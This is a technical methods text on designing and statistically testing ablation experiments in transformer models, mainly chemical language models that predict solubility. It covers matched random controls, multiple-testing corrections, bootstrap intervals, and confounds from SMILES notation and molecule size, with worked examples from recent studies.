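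Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched their comparison neurons by both number and layer. They studied "Rosetta neurons", whose activity patterns recur in independently trained models, and found 2,672 of them in Pythia-160M, a language model with 36,864 neurons (as many as the solubility model). They zeroed these neurons, then zeroed 2,672 others with the same distribution over the layers, and repeated the control with five random draws. Zeroing the Rosetta neurons disproportionately damaged the model's text predictions.

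Activation size matters because a head with a large output causes a large disturbance when it changes. The relevant size is the average length of the change that the ablation makes to the residual stream:

$$s_h = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \big\lVert \big(a_t(x_i) - r\big)\, W_O^{h} \big\rVert$$

Here *T*<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens in molecule *i*, and *W*<sub>O</sub><sup>h</sup> is the head's block of the output matrix. A layer with 12 heads may contain only one or two whose *s* is close to that of head 3. One can also leave head 3 in place and add a random vector of length *s* to its output, similar to one of Quirke's transfer controls. This control matches layer and size exactly, but the later layers may hardly use a random direction, which would make it too weak a comparison.

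Comparing a head only with others that write equally large outputs to the residual stream can hide its importance, because the size of its output may be the reason it matters. It is therefore worth reporting the effect of ablation against both size-matched and unmatched controls.

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several of these controls on the same models. They looked for "keystone neurons", units with strong activity on four very different prompts (general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task). They count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in attention as well as in the feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found 90 keystone neurons among about 1.2 million. The table gives accuracy on two of their four benchmarks:

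| Neurons zeroed | Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.713 | 0.496 | 0.757 | 0.748 |
| Keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal number, random | 0.706 | 0.486 | 0.745 | 0.688 |
| Equal number, random, only in attention keys | 0.702 | 0.482 | 0.758 | 0.628 |
| Equal number, large weights | 0.676 | 0.295 | 0.452 | 0.108 |

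In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating random neurons lowered the mathematics score by 0.06, but ablating neurons with large weights lowered it by 0.64 out of a possible 0.748. Compared only with random neurons, the keystone neurons would look far more exceptional than they are. The effect also depended on the type of matrix. Ablating random neurons in the attention keys lowered the mathematics score to 0.628, while ablating the same number in the attention queries left it at 0.760.

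An accuracy of 0 is also hard to interpret, because the general-knowledge test offers four answers and guessing would score about 0.25. A model that scores 0 has probably stopped giving answers in the required form, so one cannot tell from the score whether it lost knowledge or its output broke down. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the keystone neurons brought all four accuracies to 0, yet perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5 on one of the two text collections.

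Ablating randomly chosen components can seriously damage a model. Zeroing 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B lowered its mathematics score from 0.942 to 0.638 and left its general knowledge score nearly unchanged (0.821 and 0.824). One random set cannot show whether this result is typical, so a random control needs many sets and a report of how much their effects vary.

### Inverse controls and dose-response curves

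In an inverse control, the experimenter ranks the heads by some measure, for example how strongly each of the 144 heads attends to hydroxyl groups, and ablates those at the bottom. If the ranking is informative, ablating the bottom five should do less damage than ablating five random heads, and ablating the top five should do more. If ablating the bottom five does as much damage as ablating the top five, the measure is a poor guide to which heads the model needs. An improvement after ablating the bottom five suggests that some of them are negative components.

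A dose-response curve extends the comparison to sets of different sizes. The experimenter ablates the top 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 heads, then the same numbers of random heads, and plots the damage against the number removed. The smaller sets provide most of the information, because as the sets approach all 144 heads, the top, bottom and random sets contain increasingly the same heads and their curves must meet.

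Ji and colleagues used such a curve to find how many random neurons they had to zero to do the same damage as zeroing the 90 keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 1,408 random neurons zeroed, the mathematics score was 0.478, close to the intact 0.496. It fell to 0.220 with 8,576 and 0.130 with 14,272. All four accuracies reached 0 only with 144,064 zeroed, about 1,600 times the number of keystone neurons. Zeroing 64 random neurons raised the general-knowledge score from 0.713 to 0.739, so differences of a few hundredths between neighbouring points on the curve mean little.

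### The Geneformer ablations

One of the fullest sets of controls comes from a study of gene expression, so its results are not evidence about chemistry models. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined Geneformer, a transformer whose input is a list of a cell's genes ranked by activity. Biologists have used the attention weights of such models to map which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov tested whether the heads with the most convincing maps contribute to the practical task of identifying genes whose activity changes when an experimenter silences another gene.

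Kendiukhov's 2026 preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used data from 280 gene-silencing experiments in one human cell line. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov scored every other gene by the attention weight between the two, and computed the AUROC (called ROC-AUC in earlier sections) for separating genes that changed from genes that did not. The average was 0.704. Kendiukhov then ranked all 324 heads (18 layers with 18 heads each) by how well their attention recovered known regulatory pairs from a curated database, and zeroed different sets of them. The preprint gives the resulting changes to four decimal places. A positive drop means that zeroing the heads made performance worse, and the *p*-values are uncorrected.

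| Heads zeroed | Drop in AUROC | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 "regulatory" heads | −0.0002 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| Top 20 | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| Top 50 | 0.0021 | 0.10 |
| Bottom 5 | −0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Bottom 10 | −0.0030 | 0.050 |
| Random 10 | 0.0029 | 0.009 |
| Random 20 | 0.0071 | below 10⁻⁸ |
| Random 50 | 0.0002 | 0.35 |

Ablating up to 50 regulatory heads had no significant effect, while ablating 20 random heads lowered the AUROC to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads are less important than random ones and that the relevant computation is spread redundantly across the network.

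The drop in AUROC from 0.704 to 0.697 is statistically significant but too small to matter much for the task. It means that, out of every 1,000 pairs of one changed and one unchanged gene, the scores put about seven more in the wrong order. The drop is about 3% of the model's margin over chance. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies between cells, without any model, gives 0.881. The *p*-value is tiny because the comparison is paired and covers 280 experiments. The reported effect size is *d* = 0.33, so the average drop is a third of its standard deviation across experiments. This implies a standard error of about 0.0013 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.005 to 0.010, which excludes zero.

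The *p*-value covers variation between experiments but not variation between random draws of 20 heads, which seems to be considerable. A different draw could easily have led to a different conclusion. Zeroing 50 random heads caused a drop of only 0.0002, smaller than the drop from zeroing 20 random heads or the top 50 regulatory heads, so the order of the two groups reverses at the largest dose. In a smaller, earlier round of random ablations, three draws gave drops of 0.0007, 0.0004 and 0.0028, and only the last was significant. A control set matched by entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, gave a drop of 0.0042.

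Another likely explanation for some of the null results is that the ablated components run too late to affect the score. Zeroing all 18 heads in layer 14 changed the AUROC by 0.0000, and so did zeroing the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15. Effects this close to zero are suspicious for such large interventions. The baseline of 0.704 equals the AUROC that Kendiukhov reports for the attention weights of layer 13. If the score comes from those weights, these ablations cannot affect it, because layer 13 computes its attention weights before its feed-forward block runs. Zeroing the feed-forward block of layer 8, which comes earlier, did change the AUROC, by 0.0053.

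The same problem could affect the main result. Attention recovers the regulatory pairs best in the later layers, with a peak at layer 15, so many of the top-ranked heads may lie after the point of measurement. Random heads drawn from the whole network would mostly lie before it. Ablating the random heads would then do more damage because of their position, regardless of what they compute. Control heads from the same layers as the regulatory heads would show whether position explains the difference.

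Kendiukhov checked that the interventions changed the model's internal activity. Giving every token equal attention in the top-ranked heads altered the model's final output 23 times as much as doing the same in an equal number of random heads. This rules out the possibility that the intervention code had no effect, but a change in layer 15 can alter the final output without altering the attention weights of layer 13.

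A later test on a second model, scGPT, measured the luck of the draw directly. It has 96 heads, and the score was how well the model's attention recovered the known regulatory pairs, with an intact AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80. Kendiukhov compared the top 20 heads with repeated draws of 20 random heads:

| Tissue | Drop, top 20 heads | Drop, random 20 heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.039 | 0.063 ± 0.041 |
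| Kidney | 0.046 | 0.077 ± 0.054 |
| Brain | 0.101 | 0.067 ± 0.045 |

Ablating the top heads causes a drop within one standard deviation of the random average in every tissue, which supports the claim that these heads are no more important than random ones. The test is not very sensitive, though. In immune tissue, the top heads would have had to cause a drop of about 0.145 to be two standard deviations above the random average.

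Like Quirke, Kendiukhov added a positive control. In simulated gene data with planted regulatory links, the prediction analysis detected the links, which raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. The simulation did not test the ablations. For the solubility model, replacing all 144 heads with constants could serve as a positive control for ablation.

### Choosing components on separate molecules

When an experimenter measures the effects of many heads and picks the largest, chance has probably made that estimate too high. Suppose none of the 144 heads matters on average, and each measured change in squared error varies around zero with a standard error of 0.028. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of the 144 estimates will average about 2.6 standard errors, or 0.074. On new molecules, the same head's measured effect would average zero. Picking the largest estimate also exaggerates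 the effects of heads that do matter, but by less.

The remedy is to choose heads on one set of molecules and measure their effects on another. With ESOL, researchers can choose heads on the 113 validation compounds and measure their effects on the 113 test compounds. The training compounds are a poor substitute because the model may have fitted them almost exactly. Keeping compounds with the same scaffold in the same set is safer, since a chance pattern in one compound is likely to recur in structurally similar compounds.

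The same rule applies to every other choice that affects the result, including the replacement value, the layer and the metric. Kendiukhov used brain cells to choose layer 13 as the main layer before looking at any of the silencing experiments. A secondary analysis used nested cross-validation, choosing the best layer on four fifths of the experiments and scoring it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. Layer 15 was chosen every time, and its AUROC of 0.743 was slightly but significantly higher than that of a simple correlation between genes. In experiments that switched genes on instead of off, the simple correlation scored higher. Testing on held-out data from the same source guards against chance results but does not show that a finding holds in a different setting.

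Repeating the selection on separate groups of inputs shows whether it is stable. Ji and colleagues identified keystone neurons with five non-overlapping sets of prompts. On average, the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by 74% to 97%, depending on the model (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). An experimenter could divide the validation compounds in the same way, and if each group yields a different top five, the list is mostly noise.

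### Ranking a head against its layer

With matched controls in hand, the simplest test is to count how many of them do at least as much damage as the tested component. For *m* controls,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{controls with } \Delta \ge \Delta_{\text{tested}}\}}{1 + m}$$

Suppose ablating head 3 in layer 5 raises the RMSE by 0.12, and ablating each of the other 11 heads in the layer changes it by 0.13, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01. Two of the 12 heads, including head 3 itself, raise the RMSE by at least 0.12, so *p* = 2/12, or 0.17. Even if head 3 had raised it the most, *p* would be 1/12, or 0.083. A single head in a 12-head layer therefore cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 when compared only with the other heads in that layer, no matter how large its effect is or how many molecules the experimenter tests.

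A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 controls. Using all 143 other heads lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1/144, or 0.007, but the controls are then no longer matched by layer. Sets of heads are easier to test because each layer contains many of them. A layer of 12 heads has 220 sets of three, so the smallest possible p-value for a set is 1/220. The 100 random sets that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses for each circuit allow a p-value as low as 1/101.

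The calculation assumes that the experimenter chose head 3 without looking at these effects. If head 3 was chosen because ablating it did the most damage on the same molecules, it will rank first by construction, and the *p*-value is meaningless. A ranking of 1 in 12 can still be informative without a significance claim. If ablating head 3 lowers performance by 0.12 and ablating any other head in the layer lowers it by no more than 0.02, the gap is worth reporting.

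### An interval for the effect

Suppose that ablating another head raises the mean squared error on the 113 test compounds by 0.04, from 0.36 to 0.40, and that the changes for individual compounds have a standard deviation of 0.30. The 95% interval for the average change is

$$0.04 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{113}} = 0.04 \pm 0.055$$

or about −0.015 to 0.095. If the intact error stays at 0.36, this corresponds to an ablated RMSE between 0.59 and 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the intact model. The data are compatible with a slight improvement and with substantial harm. It would be just as wrong to call the head unnecessary as to call it necessary.

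If the average and spread stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with about 217 compounds. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.04, the test set would need about 440, four times the size of the ESOL test set. One way to get more compounds is to fine-tune ten models, each with a different tenth of ESOL held out, and measure each compound's ablation effect in the model that did not train on it. That would give 1,128 measurements, but the claim would then be about ten related models instead of one.

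Even this precision depends on comparing the intact and ablated errors compound by compound. If the experimenter treated them as two unrelated samples, and the prediction errors were normally distributed, the margin would be about ±0.14 instead of ±0.055. Squared error varies mostly because some compounds are harder to predict than others, and subtracting each compound's intact error from its ablated error removes that variation.

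The formula works for averages. For RMSE, ROC-AUC or any other metric, a paired bootstrap gives an interval by resampling the test set:

```
for b = 1 to 10,000:
    draw 113 test compounds at random, with replacement
    effect[b] = RMSE(ablated, drawn compounds) - RMSE(intact, drawn compounds)

interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of effect
```

Each draw uses the same compounds for both models, which keeps their predictions paired. The predictions are already in the saved table, so the bootstrap requires no further model runs. The number of draws affects how precisely the ends of the interval are estimated, because with 200 draws only five lie beyond each end.

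The bootstrap treats the 113 compounds as independent, but compounds with the same scaffold tend to respond alike. If the test set consists of groups of five related compounds whose changes have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as it would be for independent compounds, and the margin grows from ±0.055 to ±0.082. Resampling whole scaffolds with all their compounds, instead of single compounds, accounts for this. Compounds without rings can each form their own group. Kendiukhov followed the same principle by resampling the 280 silencing experiments rather than the 559,720 pairs of genes they contain.

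Bootstrapping adds no information about kinds of compounds missing from the test set. If the set contains one nitro compound, about 37% of the resamples will omit it and others will include it several times. The resulting interval may be wide, but its information about nitro compounds will still come from that one molecule. Skewed measurements cause a similar problem. In *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction*, Mostafanejad, Saxe and Crawford (2026) found cross-validation results for solubility hard to assess fairly because the measured values had a large spread and a strongly skewed distribution.

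To claim that head 3 matters more than a control, the experimenter should compute a confidence interval for the difference between their effects on the same compounds. It isn't enough that one effect is significant and the other is not. For example, an effect of 0.06 with an interval of 0.01 to 0.11 is significant, and an effect of 0.04 with an interval of −0.01 to 0.09 is not, but the two effects differ by only 0.02.

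### Testing 144 heads at once

If no head matters and an experimenter tests all 144 at a significance threshold of 0.05, about 7 (144 × 0.05) will appear significant by chance. A report of seven important heads from such a search is therefore consistent with chance alone. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would exceed 99.9%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144 = 0.00035. It limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, at the cost of missing many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. The experimenter sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

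$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{144} \times 0.05$$

Every head up to that rank counts as significant. Suppose that the six smallest *p*-values are as follows, and that the other 138 are above 0.05:

| Rank | *p* | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Passes Benjamini–Hochberg | Passes Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00035 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00069 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.00104 | Yes | No |
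| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.00139 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.0030 | 0.00174 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.0100 | 0.00208 | No | No |

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for candidates, since the experimenter can test the four heads again on new compounds. Bonferroni is better if a single false positive would undermine the claim. If the *p*-values come from random resampling, at least 2,879 draws are necessary for any head to pass the Bonferroni threshold. With 1,000 draws, the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.001, which is too large to pass.

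The correction for multiple testing has to include every test the experimenter ran, even unreported ones. Testing 144 heads with three replacement values and two metrics makes 864 tests. Kendiukhov applied Benjamini–Hochberg to all 95 *p*-values in the study, and 63 remained significant. The *p*-value for the bottom-10 ablation rose from 0.050 to 0.063 after correction.

Testing fewer heads is often the better remedy. If an experimenter uses the validation compounds to pick five heads and tests only those on the test compounds, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 instead of 0.00035.

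### Repeating the fine-tuning

All of these intervals concern one trained model. Fine-tuning starts from random readout weights and presents the compounds in random order, so a second run may give the same accuracy while relying on different heads. A claim about how this kind of model predicts solubility therefore needs several runs with different random seeds, each with its own ablations. The split into training, validation and test compounds should stay the same in every run, because otherwise a compound used to choose a head in one run could be in the test set of another.

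The runs can be compared head by head only if they start from the same pretrained encoder, because then head 3 in layer 5, for example, begins with the same weights each time. If the encoders were pretrained separately, the head that matches ring digits in one may have a different number in the other, or no counterpart.

Mostafanejad and colleagues measured how much randomness affects pretraining. They pretrained models of three sizes on about 95 million molecules, with five random seeds for each size, and reported the mean with an interval based on the *t* distribution:

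$$\bar{x} \pm t_{N-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here *N* is the number of runs and *s* is their standard deviation. The largest model filled in 95.95% of hidden tokens correctly, with a margin of 0.46 percentage points. Such stable accuracy does not show that the models share an internal mechanism. The researchers did not judge significance when they had three runs or fewer.

The factor *t* widens the interval when there are few runs. The margin is 2.5 times the standard deviation with three runs, 1.2 times with five and 0.7 times with ten. Suppose that ablating head 3 raises the RMSE by 0.12, 0.05, 0.09, −0.01 and 0.10 in five fine-tuning runs. The average is 0.07, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.134. The first three runs have a higher average, 0.087, and a smaller standard deviation, but their interval is wider and just includes zero.

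Testing more compounds makes the estimated effect in each run more precise, but it cannot make up for having too few runs. To account for chance variation in both, an experimenter can repeatedly resample the runs and the compounds with replacement, average the ablation effect over each combined sample, and compute an interval from those averages. This interval tends to be too narrow when there are only a few runs, so the experimenter should also report the result of each run.

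Ablation studies also need a rule for excluding failed runs. Mostafanejad and colleagues disclosed that they left out a pretraining run of their largest model that had diverged. In an ablation study, the experimenter should use the intact model's validation error to decide whether to exclude a run, and should decide before measuring any ablation effect in that run.

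## Separating chemistry from notation and molecule size

Ablating a head can harm solubility predictions far more than ablating any matched control, even if the head has no special role in solubility. Suppose a head matches the pairs of digits that mark ring closures in a molecule's string. Without it, later layers may process the ring as an open chain, which makes the solubility prediction worse. Predictions of toxicity and boiling point would also get worse, because they too depend on reading the string correctly.

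Molecule size can lead to the same error, but less visibly. Pentane is `CCCCC` and octane is `CCCCCCCC`. If no head moves information between tokens, every carbon in both strings has the same vector, so the two averages that reach the readout are identical. (The exception is a tokenizer that adds a marker once per string, since the marker's share of the average shrinks as the string grows.) Octane is roughly a hundred times less soluble than pentane, so a head that supplies string length can be very useful for predicting solubility. Ablating that head would harm the predictions, which would show that the head is necessary but not that it detects polar groups or hydrogen bonding.

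### Position features in MoLFormer

Kenneth and colleagues looked for such signals in the public version of MoLFormer. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12, using about 2.2 million SMILES strings. Each autoencoder had 3,072 features, of which 128 could be active at a time.

Many features in the early layers track a token's position in the string. The researchers computed the rank correlation between a feature's strength and token position within each molecule, averaged it over molecules, and called the feature a position feature if the average was at least 0.6 in absolute value. One layer 1 feature grows stronger on non-aromatic carbons toward the end of the string. A layer 6 feature responds to closing parentheses and weakens toward the end, with a correlation of −0.99. Position features become rarer in later layers, where more features respond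 to an atom in a particular chemical setting.

A rank correlation within one string cannot show whether a feature tracks absolute or relative position. If it tracks absolute position, its maximum value is higher in longer strings, so the model can use that maximum as a measure of molecule size.

The researchers then compared how non-canonical and invalid strings changed the features. They wrote up to five non-canonical strings for each of 20,000 molecules, and made about 300,000 invalid strings by introducing errors such as unmatched parentheses, unclosed rings and impossible bonds. The non-canonical strings changed the features more, even though only the invalid ones fail to describe a molecule. This is probably because an error such as `c2ccccc1` for `c1ccccc1` alters one token without changing the order, whereas starting from another atom rearranges the whole string. Most of the strongly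 shifted features were position features in layer 1, but from layer 6 onward most were not.

To test whether the disturbance spreads from the position features, Kenneth and colleagues took 21,545 pairs of canonical and non-canonical strings with equal numbers of tokens. They ran the model on the non-canonical string but gave the position features their values from the canonical one. They call this ablation, but the inserted values are informative, so it is a restoration test. The outcome was the number of features that still differed strongly between the two kinds of string:

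| Layers with restored position features | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The number of shifted features in layer 3 rose sharply, for position features and others |
| 1 and 3 | Far fewer shifted non-position features in layers 9 and 12 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | One shifted non-position feature left in layer 9 and none in layer 12 |

Kenneth and colleagues infer that layer 3 is key to correcting the representation. But the surge in layer 3 could also be an artefact of the intervention, which pairs position signals from one string with tokens in the order of another, a combination that no real string produces. Some repair in later layers is expected, because restoring more activity from the canonical run brings everything downstream closer to that run. Restoring an equal number of non-position features would have shown whether the repair depends on position in particular. The experiment measured internal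 features, not predicted properties, so it does not show how much a solubility prediction depends on position.

The researchers fitted linear models to the autoencoder features for 21 drug-related properties. Solubility was easiest to predict from layer 1 (RMSE 1.65) and lipophilicity from layer 12 (0.75). The solubility result varied a lot between data splits (standard deviation 0.35), but it is consistent with the suspicion that much of solubility can be predicted from simple facts about the string. Removing the three features with the largest coefficients did not significantly harm the linear models, while removing 512 or more did. Because that experiment removes inputs from a linear model fitted afterward, it shows how widely the information is spread but doesn't identify which features MoLFormer's own readout would use.

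### Several strings for one molecule

Solubility does not depend on how a chemist writes the molecule down, so an ablation effect that concerns solubility should be similar for every valid string. Write *d*<sub>ik</sub> for the change in prediction when an experimenter ablates a head on string *k* of molecule *i*. With *K* strings, the average and the spread are

$$\bar d_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k d_{ik}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \big(d_{ik} - \bar d_i\big)^2}$$

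Acetaminophen can be written as the SMILES strings `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` (the canonical form), `Oc1ccc(NC(C)=O)cc1` and `c1cc(O)ccc1NC(C)=O`. Suppose that ablating one attention head changes a model's predictions for these strings by −0.50, −0.47 and −0.53, and ablating another changes them by −0.50, +0.10 and −0.20. The two heads have the same effect on the canonical string, but the standard deviation across the three strings is 0.03 for the first head and 0.30 for the second. The second head's effect therefore depends mostly on how the string is written.

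A small spread does not prove that a head encodes chemistry, because all three strings contain a pair of ring digits, and a head that matches those digits would be necessary for each string.

The test also requires a model that handles all the strings before ablation, and many models do not. Sieben and Zimmermann (2026), in *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, found that different strings for one molecule gave very different embeddings, and that pretraining on varied strings barely helped. *MolecularIQ* (2026) found a related weakness in general language models, which counted parts of a molecule less accurately when the strings had a random atom order, explicit single and double bonds in aromatic rings, or unusual ring numbers.

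*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on randomly ordered strings made a model's predictions more consistent across up to 100 strings per molecule. The paper measures consistency as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For solubility, the plain standard deviation is safer, because log solubility is close to zero for compounds that dissolve at about one mole per litre, and dividing by a mean near zero would greatly exaggerate small differences.

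Converting every input to canonical SMILES makes a model's predictions identical across strings for the same molecule, which hides any sensitivity to notation. Kang, Pyeon and Jung (2026), in *SAT*, tested six-layer MoLFormer models on 100 molecules with ten strings each. The models that canonicalized their input gave the same predictions and fragment contributions for every string. With a tokenizer that did not canonicalize, the ranking of fragments by contribution changed with the string (average rank agreement 0.901, where 1 is perfect). An experimenter who ablates heads in a canonicalizing model has to bypass that step, or the spread across strings will be zero for every head.

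### What length and ring counts explain

*Molecules Meet Language* (Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the chemistry a model appears to encode follows from simple properties of the string. Its Transformer-VAE compresses a molecule into one vector and rebuilds the string from it. The dataset contained 794,403 molecules, written in SELFIES, a notation in which every string decodes to a valid molecule.

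After training, they fitted linear probes that predict computed properties from the vector. They also recorded four confounds for each string: length, number of branch tokens, number of ring tokens, and token entropy (a measure of how varied the tokens are). Length had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the number of heavy atoms (all atoms except hydrogen) and 0.946 with molecular weight. A probe could therefore score well on either property by recovering only the string's length from the vector.

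Their correction is called residualization. They first predicted each property *y* from the confounds *C* alone, using a linear model *g* fitted on the training molecules, and kept only what this left unexplained:

$$y_{\text{res}} = y - g(C)$$

A new probe then had to predict *y*<sub>res</sub> from the vector. *R*² is the share of variance that the probe explains:

| Property | *R*², original | *R*², residualized |
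|---|---|---|
| Heavy-atom count | 0.975 | 0.655 |
| Molecular weight | 0.948 | 0.592 |
| Number of rotatable bonds | 0.691 | 0.475 |
| Polar surface area | 0.806 | 0.686 |
| Computed logP | 0.797 | 0.686 |
| Fraction of saturated carbons | 0.895 | 0.831 |

Scores for the size-related properties fell the most. A simpler model in the same study had almost the same original score for heavy atoms (0.962) but only 0.381 after the correction, so the two models differed much more than their original scores suggested.

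Residualization does not remove the confounds completely. The corrected probe directions still overlapped with the directions for length and ring count more than random directions would. A linear correction also leaves any nonlinear relationship in place. When Elabid and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, the corrected score for heavy atoms rose to 0.933, and some of that increase could come from length effects that the linear correction missed.

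These are results about probes and computed properties, not about ablation, but the method transfers. For an ablated head, the quantity to correct is the change in prediction *d*<sub>i</sub>:

$$d_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{tokens}_i + \beta_2\,\text{branches}_i + \beta_3\,\text{rings}_i + \beta_4\,\text{heavy atoms}_i + u_i$$

If the four counts explain nearly all the variation in *d*, the head's effect follows molecule size and notation. If compounds with a hydroxyl group still have clearly lower *u* than the rest, the head does something more specific. The fit can use unlabelled molecules because it doesn't require measured solubilities.

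Adjusting for atom and token counts can correct too much. A hydroxyl group on a ring adds one heavy atom and, written as `(O)`, three tokens, so the adjustment removes part of the group's real effect. Larger molecules also tend to be less soluble for physical reasons, so a head whose effect disappears after the correction may be using molecule size legitimately.

Matching avoids the regression. Pentane, `CCCCC`, and butan-1-ol, `CCCCO`, both have five tokens and five heavy atoms, and neither has a ring or a branch. Butan-1-ol is more than a thousand times more soluble. Suppose the intact model predicts −3.2 for pentane and 0.0 for butan-1-ol, a gap of 3.2:

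| Ablated head | Pentane | Butan-1-ol | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Head that supplies length | −4.1 | −0.9 | 3.2 |
| Head that responds to hydroxyl groups | −3.3 | −1.4 | 1.9 |

Ablating the first head shifts both predictions by 0.9 log units, so the gap between them stays the same. Ablating the second head narrows the gap by 1.3 log units, which neither string length nor atom count can explain.

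A general claim needs many matched pairs, and ESOL has too few. Kang and colleagues kept only pairs whose changed group fitted their division of molecules into fragments. ESOL yielded 210 such pairs, but only 13 had both molecules in the test set. An experimenter can build more pairs by editing the structures of test compounds, because calculating the gap between the model's predictions for two molecules requires no labels. Ablating the head on these pairs shows how it affects the predictions, but not whether the gap was correct before ablation.

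### What an untrained model already supplies

Some chemical structure is so plain in a molecule's text notation that a network can represent it without training. In *Probing Chemical Language Models*, Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026) tested whether eight pretrained models and six models with random weights represented 78 substructures. At each layer, they fitted a linear classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a molecule contained a given substructure.

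The untrained models already encoded rings well in the first layer. For aromatic rings, pretraining slightly lowered the score in the upper layers of most models, probably because a classifier only has to detect the lower-case letters that denote aromatic atoms. Pretraining helped with carboxylic acids, phenols, amides and ketones, which have no such marker.

Sieben and Zimmermann found much the same with a different test. They made 1,000 pairs of molecules for each of ten small chemical edits and trained a classifier to tell the edited molecules from the originals. An untrained encoder did as well overall as their pretrained ones, but it failed when both molecules contained the same tokens in a different order, as when two groups on a ring move from opposite positions to closer ones.

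A probe that finds rings in layer 1 is therefore weak evidence that training put them there, and an ablation that harms ring compounds has the same weakness. Karnysheva and colleagues also trained MoLFormer on the property data from random weights, which shows how much of the accuracy comes from pretraining. The errors are RMSE:

| | Predicting the mean | From random weights | From pretrained weights |
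|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility (ESOL) | 2.057 | 0.808 | 0.587 |
| Lipophilicity | 1.013 | 0.832 | 0.565 |

Without pretraining, the model achieves 85% of the pretrained model's improvement over predicting the mean for solubility, and 40% for lipophilicity. The researchers did not tune the training settings separately for the randomly initialized models, so the real difference may be smaller. A component that matters for solubility could easily have acquired its role from about 900 labelled compounds, so it would be wrong to attribute that role to chemistry learned from millions of molecules during pretraining.

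To use an untrained model as a control, an experimenter freezes a random encoder, fits a readout on the training compounds, and ablates heads exactly as in the trained model. Heads with random weights are interchangeable, so a trained head in layer 5 has no single counterpart. The experimenter therefore compares it with all 12 heads in layer 5 of, say, ten random encoders, which gives 120 effects. If ablating the trained head raises the RMSE by 0.12 and ablating most of the random heads raises it by about as much, the damage comes from disturbing a representation to which the readout was fitted.

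Random heads can also appear to have little effect because networks usually start with small weights, so an untrained head may write very little to the residual stream. Sieben and Zimmermann built a better control for a related purpose. They shuffled the entries of each trained weight matrix, or redrew them with the same mean and variance, and copied the normalization settings unchanged. This preserves the scale of the weights but destroys what they encode. On QM7, a quantum-chemistry task, the scrambled encoders reproduced 96% of the benefit of pretraining, compared with only 12% on BACE, which concerns inhibitors of an enzyme. The benefit an unlearned network can provide depends heavily on the property being predicted, so the control has to use the same property as the claim.

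### Harm to other properties

Testing selectivity requires a model that predicts several properties from one encoder. An experimenter can fine-tune the encoder on all of them together, or keep the encoder that was fine-tuned on solubility and fit extra readouts to its pooled vector. Joint fine-tuning trains the encoder for every property, but any conclusion then applies to the joint model rather than the solubility model. Extra readouts leave the solubility model unchanged, but they may perform poorly if fine-tuning has discarded information they need.

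Two comparison properties cover most of the confounds. One is heavy-atom count, which tests for size. The other should require the model to use the molecule's structure but be unrelated to solubility. Kang and colleagues constructed a property that could serve as the second by giving each kind of atom environment (element, number of neighbours, aromaticity and hydrogens) a weight and adding up the weights over the molecule. If the weights are random, the total has no chemical meaning, but a model still has to work out which atoms are bonded to predict it. A large weight on aromatic carbons would make the total correlate with ring count, so the experimenter should redraw the weights until the total is nearly uncorrelated with both solubility and heavy-atom count.

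Software can compute both properties for the ESOL compounds, so all three tasks use the same test molecules. A common scale is the loss in *R*², which is the rise in mean squared error divided by the variance of the property:

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{intact}}}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

Here are two hypothetical heads:

| | Solubility | Heavy-atom count | Random-weight score |
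|---|---|---|---|
| *R*², intact model | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| *R*², head A ablated | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| *R*², head B ablated | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
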